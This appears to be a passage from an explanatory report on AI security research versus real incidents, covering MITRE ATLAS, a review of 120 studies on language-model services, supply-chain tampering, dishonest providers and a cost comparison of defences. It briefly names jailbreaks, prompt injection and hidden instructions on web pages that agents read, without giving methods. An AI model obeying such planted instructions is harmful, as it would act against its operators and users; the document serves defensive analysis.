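MITRE's ATLAS, the best-known collection of attacks on AI, includes both real incidents and research. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, which began grading techniques as feasible (shown to work in research), demonstrated or realized. MITRE (2026) has since reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one project. This growth shows that the catalogue's coverage has broadened, especially on agents, but not that attacks have become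 more frequent.

None of these incidents involved Rowhammer or another hardware attack. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a honeypot records only attacks on the services it imitates, and an operator may mistake a deliberate bit flip for an accident. The records do show that attackers can often get what they want without attacking the hardware.

### What researchers study

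Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies, published from 2020 to 2026, of language models offered as services. Of these, 53 (44.2%) concerned behavioural integrity, which means that the model follows the rules set by its provider and the application's developer. Jailbreaks and prompt injection violate this goal. Only 16 studies (13.3%) dealt with any of three other goals:

- Service integrity: customers get the model they paid for and an honest bill, and model files run no hidden code.
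- Availability and cost: the service keeps working at a reasonable cost even under attack.
- Accountability: people can trace outputs to a model and audit its behaviour.

The remaining goals were the confidentiality of user data (38.3%) and of models and applications (20.8%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some studies addressed several goals.

The gap between research and incidents is widest for attacks through suppliers. Only five of the 120 studies considered an attacker who tampers with training data, model files or software libraries, and none of the 50 defences addressed this kind of attacker. Yet attackers have put malicious code into LiteLLM and model files. Research on ordinary software packages covers part of this problem, but the review did not include it.

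The provider can also be the threat, since it could read customers' prompts, replace an advertised model with a cheaper one, or overstate the number of tokens used. One study cited in the review tested 31 access points to Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 gave answers whose statistical distribution differed from that of Meta's original weights. Different settings or quantization could explain these differences, so they don't prove that the providers were dishonest.

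Of the 50 defences, 20 were meant to protect customers from the provider. All ten that relied on cryptography or special hardware needed the provider's cooperation. Customers could adopt only six of the 20 on their own. Five of these alter or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt, and the sixth tests statistically whether the service is running the advertised model. These six give weaker protection, since removing a name from a medical question, for example, still leaves the illness visible.

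The true share of studies on behavioural integrity is probably higher than 44.2%, and the share on the three neglected goals lower than 13.3%, because of how Zhou and colleagues selected studies. They included only representative studies of behavioural integrity, because there were so many, but tried to find every study of the other goals and ran extra searches for service integrity and availability. If the field had ten times as many behavioural studies as the review included, and the extra ones addressed no other goal, the shares would be about 89% and 3%.

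The review can't show whether researchers neglect hardware. It excluded general cloud and hardware security unrelated to running models, and studies of models that are not language services, so much of the Rowhammer research on image classifiers would fall outside it. It also drew on academic literature, while companies and independent researchers report many framework flaws in advisories. The number of papers also doesn't measure how much work a problem needs, since one good defence may be more useful than 50 papers on attacks.

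### The dispute over priorities

Some researchers think the field pays too much attention to attacks that only work in a laboratory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most published attacks on models rely on calculating gradients, which may not be how real attackers work. Attackers can reach the same goals by ordinary means. For example, someone who wants a company's model can steal the password to the server that stores it instead of sending the model thousands of carefully chosen questions, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that many attackers would do so.

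Much research on models leaves this route out. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, assumes that the network is already protected against unauthorised access. This is a reasonable limit for a survey, and the guide doesn't claim that attacks on models matter more. But an operator who followed only such a guide could prepare for adversarial examples and still leave a gateway open to the internet.

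Banerjee and colleagues argue for defences at every stage of training and use, because attackers can combine weaknesses and no single defence covers them all. They also recommend extending ordinary security to new hardware. GPUs and other AI chips need the protections against memory bugs that CPUs have long had, such as loading programs at random addresses.

The two positions conflict mainly when money is short. Suppose an operator faces a 10% chance per year of a break-in through exposed software and a 0.1% chance of a Rowhammer attack by another tenant, and either would cost $1 million. If closing the exposed ports prevents half of the break-ins, it saves an average of

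0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

a year. Renting dedicated GPUs prevents the Rowhammer attack and saves

0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

These probabilities are invented, but the order is probably right for most operators. If the loss were $1 billion, as it might be for a company with very valuable weights, closing the ports would still be the better first step. But the dedicated GPUs would then save $1 million a year on average, so the operator should probably pay for both.

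Past incidents are a poor guide to what attackers will do once they adapt. If operators close the easy routes, well-funded attackers have more reason to try the harder ones. Developers can often fix a software flaw in days, but a weakness in memory chips may last until the owner replaces the hardware. Research on hardware attacks therefore has to start long before criminals use them.

Ordinary security also can't replace protection for the model when strangers control its input. A patched server with strong passwords will still process an image of an altered stop sign, and an agent that reads web pages will still encounter hidden instructions. Operators of such systems can't put off defending the model, even if few attacks on models appear in CISA's catalogue.
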